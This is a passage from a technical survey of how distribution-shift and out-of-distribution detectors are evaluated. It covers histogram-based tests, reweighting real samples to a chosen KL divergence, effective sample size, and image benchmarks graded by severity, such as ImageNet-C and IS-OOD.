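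They tested this on 250 pairs of Gaussians in each of 2, 8, 32 and 64 dimensions, using CCM to set the sKL to 1. One set-up used 4,096 training samples and batches of 64, and the other used 16,384 training samples and batches of 256. False alarms stayed below 5% on average in every dimension. The textbook threshold for the Pearson statistic gave more false alarms because it assumes the bin probabilities are known exactly. A t-test on the log-likelihoods under a fitted Gaussian also failed to control false alarms properly.

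QuantTree's histograms had more power than both histograms with bins around randomly chosen training samples and histograms with splits chosen to approximate the density. But power fell clearly with dimension for every method. Boracchi and colleagues call this consistent with detectability loss, although the theorem covers only monitors of the log-likelihood, not histograms.

A histogram also loses power because its cuts miss many of the components. With 32 bins, QuantTree makes 31 cuts, each along a random component. In 64 dimensions, these cuts involve only about 25 different components on average, and the histogram contains no information about the others. When a shift of fixed sKL spreads over more components, each cut captures less of it. Using 128 bins would raise the average to about 55 components, but a batch of 64 inputs would then leave at least half the bins empty. The growing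 share of rotation in CCM's shifts as the dimension rises may also have contributed.

### Kernel QuantTree in four dimensions and in 128

QuantTree's cuts run parallel to the axes, so its performance depends on how the data are oriented. The usual fix is to rotate the data first with principal component analysis (PCA), which aligns the axes with the directions of greatest variance, but this sometimes makes detection worse. Stucchi and colleagues replaced the cuts with balls around selected training samples. They measured distance using Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance, and a weighted Mahalanobis distance based on a fitted mixture of four Gaussians. With this method, rotating or translating all the data does not change the alarms.

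The comparison used four-dimensional data with 4,096 training samples. The table gives the AUROC for whole batches, not single inputs. SPLL (semiparametric log-likelihood) is a monitor based on a Gaussian mixture, and Equal Intensity K-Means builds its bins by clustering. The histograms used 16 bins for batches of 128 and 32 bins for batches of 64.

| Detector | One Gaussian, batch 128 | Two Gaussians, batch 128 | One Gaussian, batch 64 | Two Gaussians, batch 64 |
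|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel QuantTree, weighted Mahalanobis | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.885 |
| Kernel QuantTree, Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.868 |
| QuantTree after PCA | 0.976 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.825 |
| SPLL | 0.996 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.859 |
| Equal Intensity K-Means | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.709 |
| Density Tree after PCA | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.652 |

SPLL did best on a single Gaussian, where its model suits the data, and Kernel QuantTree did best on a mixture of two. The divergence is fixed at 1 only in the single-Gaussian columns and may be lower for the mixture. The detectors can still be ranked within a column, because all of them were tested on the same kind of shift, but a lower divergence may explain part of the drop in performance from one Gaussian to two.

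In higher dimensions they measured false alarms and not detection at fixed divergence. The target was 5%, and for a single Gaussian in 128 dimensions the rates were:

| Distance used for the bins | 4,096 training samples | 16,384 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4.91% | not reported |
| Mahalanobis | 16.52% | 5.31% |
| Weighted Mahalanobis | 77.74% | 5.45% |

The paper proves that the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the data, so its explanation, a poor mixture fit, can't fully account for a rate of 78%. A likely cause is that the detector estimates its distance function from the same samples it uses to size the bins, while the proof assumes that the function is fixed in advance. With 4,096 training samples in 128 dimensions, the estimated squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 128 for the training samples and about 132 for new ones. This gap is a quarter of a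 standard deviation, enough to make a batch of 128 unshifted inputs look slightly too spread out. The Euclidean version estimates no covariance and doesn't have this problem, but it was a weak detector on most of the real datasets.

An experiment on 2,400-dimensional data shows why high-dimensional tests need a known shift size. Stucchi and colleagues tried to distinguish flocking from non-flocking groups of animals after reducing the data to 32 principal components. QuantTree and all three versions of Kernel QuantTree had an AUROC of 1.00, so the test couldn't rank them. The researchers concluded that the two classes were very far apart, and expected that a small offset added to every component would have been just as easy to detect.

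### Delay in online monitoring

A batch test gives no result until its batch is full. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams* (Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, 2024) adapts Kernel QuantTree to update after every input. The monitor keeps a running average of the share of inputs that fall in each bin, with a weight of 5% on each new input and gradually less on older ones. It compares these shares with the expected ones using a Pearson statistic. A sequence of thresholds keeps the chance of a false alarm constant at every step, which sets the average time to a false alarm.

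Detectors are now judged by their delay, the number of inputs between the shift and the alarm. The experiments used Gaussian data in 2 to 64 dimensions and CCM shifts with an sKL between 0.5 and 3. Each setting had 4,000 streams, with the shift at input 300. At an sKL of 1, delays grew with dimension. Up to 16 dimensions, the Mahalanobis version had the shortest delay of the methods that kept to the intended false-alarm rate. In 64 dimensions, it no longer controlled false alarms well with 4,096 training samples, for the same reason as the batch version.

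In four dimensions, delays fell for every method as the sKL rose, and the new method's lead was largest at an sKL of 0.5. The other methods included an online version of QuantTree, SPLL and Scan-B, which uses MMD. The delays for SPLL and Scan-B are hard to compare with the rest. According to the text, false alarms were under control for all the methods, but according to a caption, these two raised them sooner than intended. A detector that raises alarms too readily also catches real shifts sooner, so its short delays are partly due to its higher false alarm rate.

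The fading average limits what the monitor can detect by waiting for more inputs. A weight of 5% gives the running shares about the same precision as a plain average of 39 inputs spread over 32 bins. Once the inputs from before the shift have faded, new inputs replace old evidence instead of adding to it. With a smaller weight, the monitor would accumulate more evidence of a faint, high-dimensional shift but respond more slowly to a large one.

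ABCD, from Heyden and colleagues, compresses each input to fewer dimensions, reconstructs it, and monitors the average reconstruction error over a window whose length adapts to the data. On ten data streams, it beat its best competitor by up to 20% in average F1 score, which reflects both missed changes and false alarms. None of its five competitors were from the QuantTree family, so ABCD and those detectors can't be ranked against each other.

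ABCD's score is probably also subject to detectability loss. If the compression is linear and keeps the principal components, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squares of the discarded components. For Gaussian data with equal variance in the discarded components, a mean shift of fixed sKL along them raises the mean of that sum by a fixed amount, while its variance grows with the number of discarded components. A shift confined to the components that the compression keeps would not change the error.

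## Reweighting real samples to a chosen divergence

CCM can turn real samples into inputs that could never occur, and its sKL is only as accurate as the fitted mixture. A test builder can avoid both problems by changing only how often each real sample appears. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) do this in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* to study how classifiers respond to shifted data.

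### Tilting the data along one feature

The builder starts with n real samples and picks a feature h(x), which assigns each sample a number, such as the brightness of an image. Sample i then gets the weight

wi = exp(λh(xi)) / Σj exp(λh(xj)).

A positive λ favours samples with a high value of h, and λ = 0 gives every sample a weight of 1/n. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If P0 is the distribution that picks each of the n samples equally often, and P1 picks them according to their weights, then

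KL(P1, P0) = Σ wi log(n wi).

Every term is known, so there is no need to fit a density, whatever the number of dimensions. The formula for the sKL is even simpler, λ times the increase in the average of h.

To reach a target divergence, the builder doubles λ until the divergence exceeds the target and then bisects, as in CCM. The divergence never falls as λ increases, because its derivative with respect to λ is λ times the variance of h under the current weights. Each trial takes one pass over n numbers.

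Bachoc and colleagues choose a new mean for h instead of a divergence. They prove that exponential weights are the only weights that reach that mean with the smallest KL(P1, P0). By tilting on several features at once, they can also change a variable's variance while keeping its mean, or change the covariance of two variables. If h is the squared length of centred data and λ is negative, the reweighted data contract towards the mean, which no roto-translation can achieve.

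One experiment reweighted 10,000 test images of handwritten digits separately for each of the 784 pixels, making that pixel lighter or darker on average. The run took about nine seconds on a laptop. The shifts were scaled by percentiles, moving a variable's mean as far as its 5th or 95th percentile, which does not hold the divergence constant. Moving the mean to the 95th percentile produces a divergence of 1.35 nats for a Gaussian variable but 2.00 for a uniform one.

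### Why the other dimensions add nothing

Tilting on h changes how often each value of h occurs. Among samples with the same value of h, all weights are equal, so the distribution of x given h stays the same. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, uses the chain rule for KL, which splits a divergence into two parts:

KL for (h, x) = KL for h + average KL for x given h.

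The second part is zero here, and h is a function of x, so the divergence of the full vector equals that of h alone, whatever the dimension of x. No detector can therefore beat one that uses only h and is given the direction of its shift.

The distributions of the other components can still change. If h is brightness, tilting a set of photographs towards higher h increases the share of beach and snow scenes rather than overexposing the indoor ones. Bachoc and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because raising one variable on its own ignores its correlations with the rest and can create artificial outliers. But a detector may then be responding to the snow, so the builder can't call the result a pure test of brightness.

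The formula is exact when the n samples are treated as the whole population. If they are draws from a larger population, tilting that population by the same λ gives a slightly different KL. For a standard Gaussian h, λ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.013 nats in any dimension, provided the builder chose h without looking at those samples. The error of the nearest-neighbour estimates used by NP-CCM is not independent of dimension in this way.

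### The Gaussian case and the effective sample size

If h is standard normal, multiplying its density by exp(λh) and rescaling gives a normal density with mean λ and variance 1. At λ = 1, the mean rises by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats in each direction, and the sKL is 1. If x is also Gaussian and h is a linear function of x, this reweighting shifts only the mean of x, by a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which Alippi and colleagues treated as the standard shift.

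The cost is that some samples now count for much more than others. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, describe the usual way to express this loss, the effective sample size 1/Σwi². It is n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. In the Gaussian case it is about n·exp(−λ²), so λ = 1 leaves 37% of n. The table assumes 10,000 samples:

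| λ | KL | sKL | Effective sample size | Weight on the 1% of samples with the highest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 7,788 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3,679 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 183 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 1.2 | 75% |

Measuring the loss from the weights themselves can understate it. In the last row, where λ = 3, the weights of a typical set of 10,000 samples would give an effective size of about 30, while the formula gives 1.2. The formula's value depends mostly on inputs about six standard deviations from the mean, and a set of this size almost never contains one.

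Perplexity, another measure of the loss, depends only on the KL. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) gives its formula as exp(−Σ wi log wi), which equals n·exp(−KL). A KL of 0.5 therefore leaves a perplexity of 61% of n, whatever the feature. The ordinary effective sample size is n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (p1/p0 − 1)² under P0. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ², with no limit on the gap, so the effective sample size can be far smaller than the perplexity.

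The KL of a reweighted dataset can't exceed log n, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. With 10,000 samples the limit is 9.2 nats, and a useful test has to stay well below it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating averages under P1 from weighted samples of P0 takes roughly exp(KL) samples. The exponent is uncertain by about the standard deviation of the log density ratio. For λ = 3, exp(KL) is 90, but that standard deviation is 3 nats, so the required sample size could be tens or hundreds of times higher.

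In one of their examples, the KL grows with dimension. Each input is a series of coin tosses, and the shift raises the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. With 100 tosses the KL is 2.0 nats, and exp(KL) is 7.5. With 1,000 tosses the KL is 20.1 nats, and exp(KL) is about 560 million. Reweighting works in high dimensions only because the builder fixes the total divergence rather than the shift per component.

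### Drawing the test data

A detector that scores one input at a time needs no resampling, because the builder can score each sample once and compute the AUROC with the weights. Batch detectors do need resampled batches, and drawing them with replacement creates duplicates. A batch of 500 drawn from 10,000 samples at λ = 1 contains about 34 duplicate pairs, compared with 12 or 13 if all weights are equal. A detector based on distances between neighbours could react to the duplicates instead of the shift.

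Keeping each sample at most once, with probability wi divided by the largest weight, avoids this. The expected number kept is one over the largest weight, which *Beyond Effective Sample Size* lists as its most conservative measure. At λ = 1 in the Gaussian example, this leaves about 350 of the 10,000 samples. The original batches should come from a separate part of the data, or the same inputs may appear in both the original and reweighted batches.

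Reweighting on a feature with a limited range discards fewer samples. Suppose h marks a subgroup that makes up 20% of the data, and the builder raises its share to 50%. The KL is 0.22 nats, and the same procedure keeps about 4,000 of 10,000 samples. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) tests detectors on shifts like this, including in retinal photographs and tissue images. It argues that single-input detection is unsuitable for such shifts because no individual image is atypical. In the 20%-to-50% example, even a detector that identifies the subgroup perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.65.

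*Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) uses weighted resampling for another purpose, to test hypotheses about a shifted distribution. It resamples observed data with known weights to imitate a sample from that distribution, then runs an ordinary test on the result. Under suitable assumptions, the test's guarantees still hold.

The choice of h matters as much as the target divergence. Among all reweightings with a given KL(P1, P0), tilting on a detector's own score raises its average score the most, which favors that detector. If h is a feature unrelated to the score, the detector can't detect the shift. The builder should therefore choose several features in advance, without reference to the detectors under test.

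λ does not measure shift size either, because its value depends on the units of h. *JAWS* (2022), which tests methods for putting error bars on predictions, tilted one dataset with coefficients of −1 and 1 and another with a coefficient of 0.00062. To make the shifts comparable, it tuned the coefficients until the effective size of a 200-sample training set fell to about 50, which amounts to holding the chi-squared divergence near 3. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) instead raised its tilting parameter from 0 to 200. Its results varied much more as the shift grew, which it attributes to the resampled test sets.

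### Mixing in a known fraction

A simpler way to weaken a shift is to dilute it. If a fraction π of the inputs comes from P1 and the rest from P0, the difference between the mixed density and p0 is π times the full difference. The chi-squared divergence squares that difference, so χ²(mixture, P0) is exactly π² times χ²(P1, P0). For KL there is only an upper bound, π times the full value, because KL is convex. For the Gaussian mean shift of one standard deviation:

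| | Full shift | 10% mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence from P0 | 1.718 | 0.0172 |
| KL(shifted, P0) | 0.5 | 0.0073 (bound: 0.05) |
| AUROC of the best detector for the full shift | 0.760 | 0.526 |

The bound is almost seven times too high here. For small shifts, KL is roughly half the chi-squared divergence, so halving an already small fraction π cuts KL to about a quarter, and a batch test needs about four times as many inputs. The AUROC of any fixed detector changes linearly with π, from 0.5 at π = 0 to its value for the full shift at π = 1.

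Mixing also works with inputs unlike anything in the original data, such as cars among animals. The chi-squared divergence and KL(mixture, P0) are then infinite for any fraction π above zero. But the mixed density is never less than (1 − π) times the original one, so KL(P0, mixture) is at most −log(1 − π), or 0.105 nats when π is 10%. This bound holds for any P1 and requires no density model. KL(P0, mixture) is also the direction that matters for a monitor that starts from P0. Some image tests use such fractions to grade their shifts.

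### Worst-case and parametric shifts

Most research on reweighting to a bounded divergence is about how badly a model could perform after a shift, not whether a detector would detect the shift. Its constructions are still useful for building detector tests.

*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) sets out a standard version, which considers every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the original and finds the one where the model does worst. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) limits the density ratio instead. Its method finds the fraction 1 − α of the data with the highest average loss, so no input can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as common. The user can also hold the distribution of some variables fixed, for instance to let doctors' habits in ordering blood tests change while the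 patient population stays the same.

They tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, using 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, the rate was 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data also had a rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy there roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. Selecting 39% of the data gives KL(P1, P0) = log(1/0.39), or 0.94 nats. The other 61% has zero weight, so KL(P0, P1) and the sKL are infinite, whereas exponential tilting keeps both finite.

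Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that the worst subset can be implausible. In a simple simulation of blood testing, the worst subset of any size below 27% has every healthy patient tested and no sick patient tested. They prefer to change a few interpretable parameters, such as the log-odds that a doctor orders a test, and to limit the overall size of that change rather than the KL. The KL produced by a given change in log-odds depends on the original probability. Raising the log-odds by 1 gives a KL of 0.11 nats if the original probability is 50%, but only 0.01 if it is 1%.

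Their experiment also shows that noisy weights can make a search for harmful shifts unreliable. A classifier identified gender in computer-generated faces with 91.2% accuracy, and they varied 31 parameters governing traits such as baldness and lipstick. Searching with reweighted data produced a shift with a predicted accuracy of 82.1%, but accuracy on new faces generated under that shift was 88.9%. The chosen weights probably gave too much influence to a few samples that happened to be misclassified. Searching with a quadratic approximation to the loss produced a more harmful shift, with an actual accuracy of 87.4%.

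Worst-case results can also change which model looks best. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), one classifier of satellite images had better average accuracy, but another did better on the worst subpopulations and held up better on images from later years. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) reports that the worst shift depends on the performance measure, so a shift chosen to raise a model's loss need not be the one that most harms decisions based on the model.

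Spini's work comes closest to a detector test. He asks how far the make-up of a population would have to shift to cancel the measured benefit of a health-insurance programme in Oregon, and the smallest such shift is again an exponential tilt. For one outcome, out-of-pocket spending, this shift has a KL divergence of 0.327. He compares it with real differences between populations, measured on five yes-or-no traits, which range from 0.127 for Oregon's own census population to 1.61 for Vermont. A test builder could choose a realistic target divergence in the same way. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) similarly uses pairs of real studies to set its limit on KL divergence.

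Spini then measures how many people a test must sample to notice that a state differs from the experiment, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| State | KL | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 0.130 | 116 |
| Texas | 0.188 | 78 |
| Florida | 0.233 | 67 |
| Michigan | 0.246 | 53 |
| California | 0.366 | 41 |

The test needs fewer people when the divergence is larger, but not in strict proportion. Michigan's KL divergence is only 6% higher than Florida's, yet the test needs 21% fewer people for Michigan.

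### What reweighting cannot create

Reweighting can't produce a kind of input that is absent from the data. For example, no weighting of a set of animal photographs will add a car to it. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in the emergency department. A detector could therefore pass every reweighted test and still miss the unfamiliar inputs it was mainly meant to catch.

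Tilting also can't change how the rest of an input depends on h. For example, making hot days more common does not reproduce the errors of a sensor that reports the wrong temperature for the same room. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar limit when using reweighting to predict a model's performance. The predictions were accurate when the population changed, but much less accurate when the system failed to join an input's data correctly.

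## Image benchmarks that grade shifts by severity

Tests of image detectors need inputs that reweighting can't supply, such as blurred photographs and unfamiliar objects. Fitting a density to photographs accurately enough to calculate a divergence is impractical, so most test builders control a setting of the transformation, such as the strength of added noise or the angle of a rotation. The setting ranks shifts of one kind by severity, but it doesn't give their size in nats.

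### Small, medium and large shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a broad test of this kind on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's pictures. They altered the test images in several ways:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual 0–255 pixel scale;
- combined rotations, translations and zooms at three strengths, with rotations of up to 10, 40 or 90 degrees;
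- adversarial changes, which are slight alterations computed to mislead a classifier;
- "knock-out", which removes images of one class;
- combinations of these.

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images (or, for knock-out, of the chosen class). The detectors checked whether a batch of 10 to 10,000 test images had shifted, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Most detectors first reduced each image to a few numbers. Some used principal components, random projections or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image, here to 32 numbers), and others used the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. They then ran either MMD or a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number. The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With K numbers, a KS detector raised an alarm if any p-value fell below 5% divided by K. Another detector trained a classifier to tell the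 two batches apart and checked whether it did better than chance.

The table gives the share of shifts detected, averaged over all the shifts:

| Detector | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's class probabilities, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS tests | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
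| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the batches | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The class probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because anyone who has deployed a classifier already has them. But the average depends on which shifts went into it. With 1,000 images, the best detector of each kind did as follows:

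| Shift | Class probabilities, KS tests | Untrained autoencoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.40 | 0.30 |

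The autoencoder with MMD was better at detecting medium and large noise, so a benchmark with more kinds of noise could have reversed the ranking. The severity labels also aren't comparable between kinds of shift. Testing the class probabilities detected 70% of the "small" geometric changes but only 10% of the "small" noise. That 10% is probably three alarms in 30 runs, when one or two would be expected by chance.

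Yet the small noise is a very large shift by KL divergence, at least on MNIST. The corners of the digit images are always black, and noise makes some of those pixels grey. A detector that checked only the corners would catch nearly every affected digit, even though the classifier has learned to ignore such details.

Knock-out is the one shift here whose divergence is easy to calculate, because it only reweights the original distribution. If ten classes are equally common, removing 10% of one class gives a KL(P1, P0) of 0.0005 nats, removing half gives 0.015, and removing all of it gives 0.105. The divergence therefore grows more than 200-fold when the fraction removed grows tenfold, from 10% to 100%.

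Rabanser and colleagues also ran their detectors on unaltered data and found a shift in MNIST itself. The sixes in its training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set. The difference did not harm the classifier, but it means that the "no shift" condition in an image benchmark may still contain a small shift.

### Five severity levels

The best-known graded image sets are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. Both contain ordinary test images corrupted by noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and other effects, with each corruption applied at five levels of severity. The classes stay the same, so these are covariate shifts.

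Severity 3 noise is a larger shift than severity 2 noise, but it need not be the same size as a severity 3 brightness shift. A simplified Gaussian model shows how much the sizes can differ. In this model, images have 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every other independent pattern varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising every pixel by 0.1 moves the mean by half a standard deviation of brightness, which gives an sKL of 0.25. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produces the same mean squared change in the pixels. But it multiplies the variance of the other 999 patterns by five, and each contributes 1.6 nats, for a total of about 1,600.

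The gap also grows with resolution. With 4,000 pixels and the same standard deviations, the brightness shift still has an sKL of 0.25, while the noise has about 6,400. Pixelation has an effectively infinite divergence even at the lowest severity, because it fills whole blocks with a single colour, which almost never happens throughout an original photograph.

Measurements on real images also show that corruptions with the same severity number lie at different distances from the original data. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of a network's features on two sets of images. They measured every CIFAR-10-C corruption at severity 5, along with a transformation they had trained themselves. Most of the corruptions, but not all, were closer to the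 original data than this transformation was.

Detectors can even respond in opposite directions to two corruptions of equal severity. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, ran common detectors on untrained networks. At the highest severity, the detectors scored blurred images as more unusual than the originals and noisy images as less unusual. These networks had learned nothing about what is normal, so the pattern must come from the corruptions themselves. Blur probably weakens activations and noise strengthens them, and many detectors treat weak activations as a sign of unfamiliar data.

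Recent evaluations often average over the corruptions anyway. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) compared its new detector with nine others on CIFAR-10-C and reported one AUROC per detector for all corruption types together. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 on five conventional sets of unfamiliar images. A simple energy score computed from the classifier's outputs did best at 0.63, and the new detector reached 0.62. Such an average is hard to interpret, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on a third of the corruptions and 0.48 on the rest would also average 0.62.

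TASTE raises a further difficulty, because its designers don't want it to respond to every large shift. It combines an estimate of the gradient of log p0 with the gradient of the classifier's output f. In theory its average score after a shift is

−E₁[ ∇f(x) · ∇log( p1(x)/p0(x) ) ],

which is large only if the shift moves the data in a direction that affects f. Kozyra and Reinert demonstrated this on a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, with the task of predicting x2 − x1. They moved the mean by 10 units in various directions, so the sKL was 100 every time. The prediction error and TASTE's score were largest when the two coordinates moved in opposite directions, and a shift of both coordinates by the same amount affected neither. The log-likelihood hardly changed with direction.

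On padded MNIST digits, translations also left the classifier's accuracy and TASTE's score almost unchanged, while rotations lowered accuracy and raised the score. A detector of this kind can therefore have low power at high severity by design, so its evaluation needs to report the loss in accuracy along with the size of the shift.

### Sorting images by measured shift

A builder can also collect many images and measure how unusual each one is, instead of choosing a setting in advance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach because labels alone separate familiar from unfamiliar images in odd ways. By label, an "African bush elephant" is outside a dataset that contains "African elephant". The paper's benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD), uses ImageNet-1K as the original data and sorts 11.6 million images from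 the much larger ImageNet-21K by their distance from it.

The distances come from CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. To separate content from style, Long and colleagues multiply each feature vector by an orthogonal matrix W and call the first half of the result semantic and the second half covariate. They learn W from text alone, since it is easy to change one aspect of a phrase and keep the other. A training example might consist of "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a truck". In the semantic half, training pulls the two dogs together and pushes the truck away by minimising

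dist(photo of dog, sketch of dog) − dist(photo of dog, photo of truck) + α,

where dist is the cosine distance and α a margin. In the covariate half it does the reverse, so that the two photos end up close together. Because CLIP aligns text with images, the same W should also split image features.

An image's degree of shift is its distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured separately in each half. Long and colleagues divide each of the two scales into eight levels, and pairing the levels gives 64 subsets.

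They checked the split by classifying ImageNet-1K images with each half. Accuracy was 70.1% with the full CLIP features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The last figure is 73 times the chance rate for 1,000 classes, so the covariate scale contains some information about content, although they describe the figure as extremely low. The two kinds of shift also tend to occur together in the data. The subset with the lowest level of both holds 472,201 images, while the subset with the highest covariate and lowest semantic level is empty.

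To fill these gaps and add more styles, Long and colleagues generated a second set, Syn-IS. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, such as "watercolor" and "stained glass", and graded each prompt by the distance from its text features to the image features of ImageNet-1K. They then used the image generator SDXL-Turbo to make 5,000 images for each of the 64 subsets. Because they computed the grade from the prompt, an image that doesn't follow its prompt has the wrong grade. They cleaned the set to reduce such errors, and they acknowledge that CLIP's text and image features don't align perfectly.

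They tested eight detectors on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. MSP scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, KNN by its distance to nearby training images in the classifier's feature space, MDS by its Mahalanobis distance to the class means, and GradNorm by the size of certain gradients. The other four modify the classifier's inputs, weights or activations before computing a score. The last two columns give the rise in AUROC per semantic level.

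| Detector | AUROC, all of ImageNet-21K | AUROC, larger semantic shifts | Rise per level, ImageNet-21K | Rise per level, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| ASH | 0.723 | 0.837 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| GradNorm | 0.701 | 0.730 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| DICE | 0.694 | 0.789 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| MSP | 0.680 | 0.795 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| KNN | 0.654 | 0.787 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| RankFeat | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
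| MDS | 0.523 | 0.589 | 0.035 | 0.027 |

ODIN and ASH lead on both sets of images. GradNorm drops from third to sixth when only the larger shifts count, because its AUROC barely rises with the semantic level.

Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the dataset. On ImageNet-21K, a higher covariate level lowered the AUROC of nearly every detector, probably because an unusual style made the content harder to recognise. On Syn-IS, where the styles are more extreme, it raised the AUROC of many detectors. Syn-IS also has no level with zero shift. Detectors did better on its lowest semantic levels than on the lowest levels of ImageNet-21K, and Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly recognise generated images as generated. Comparing the shifted images with generated images of the original classes in a plain style would help to separate this effect from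 the intended shift.

### Are detectors more sensitive to style than to content?

Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about covariate shift. They built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 photographs in 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K but come from the same parent collection, so the images differ from ImageNet-1K in content but very little in style. They excluded broader and narrower versions of ImageNet-1K classes, removed all organisms because their categories overlap, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could tell apart from those in ImageNet-1K.

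For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in other forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They divided both sets into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, then fitted a line to AUROC against distance for each set. For three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct), the line for ImageNet-R started significantly higher, which suggests that these detectors detect a change of style more easily than a change of content at the same distance. The difference was not significant for MSP.

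The starting points give only a partial comparison, because the slopes differ too. ReAct's lines start at 0.74 and 0.40, but the lower one is steeper, so the gap narrows until they cross at a distance of about 0.93.

More direct evidence comes from pitting the two sets against each other. Averaged over 13 networks, ViM scored a rendition of a familiar class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class 64% of the time, compared with 52% for MSP. With the threshold set to reject 75% of the new-class photographs, the detectors also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly:

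| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |

This sensitivity can make a detector look better than it is. ASH's AUROC was 0.055 higher than MSP's on OpenImage-O, a set of unfamiliar images from another source, but 0.003 lower on ImageNet-OOD.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. IS-OOD's covariate levels cover a narrow range of styles because ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs, while ImageNet-R was collected to differ in style. One semantic level in IS-OOD is also not the same amount of shift as one covariate level, and wider covariate levels would produce a larger change per level. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by placing both kinds of shift on one scale, but their comparison is fair only if the underlying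 features weight style and content correctly, and there is no agreed standard for that.

### Training a generator to make shifted images

Mukhoti and colleagues built the distinction between style and content into a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They measured visual difference with LPIPS, a distance between two images in the features of a trained network. For content they used an ensemble of T classifiers and its mutual information,

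MI(x) = H( average of the T predictions ) − average of the T values of H,

where H is the entropy of a prediction. MI is high when the classifiers are individually confident but disagree, which suggests that the image belongs to none of their classes.

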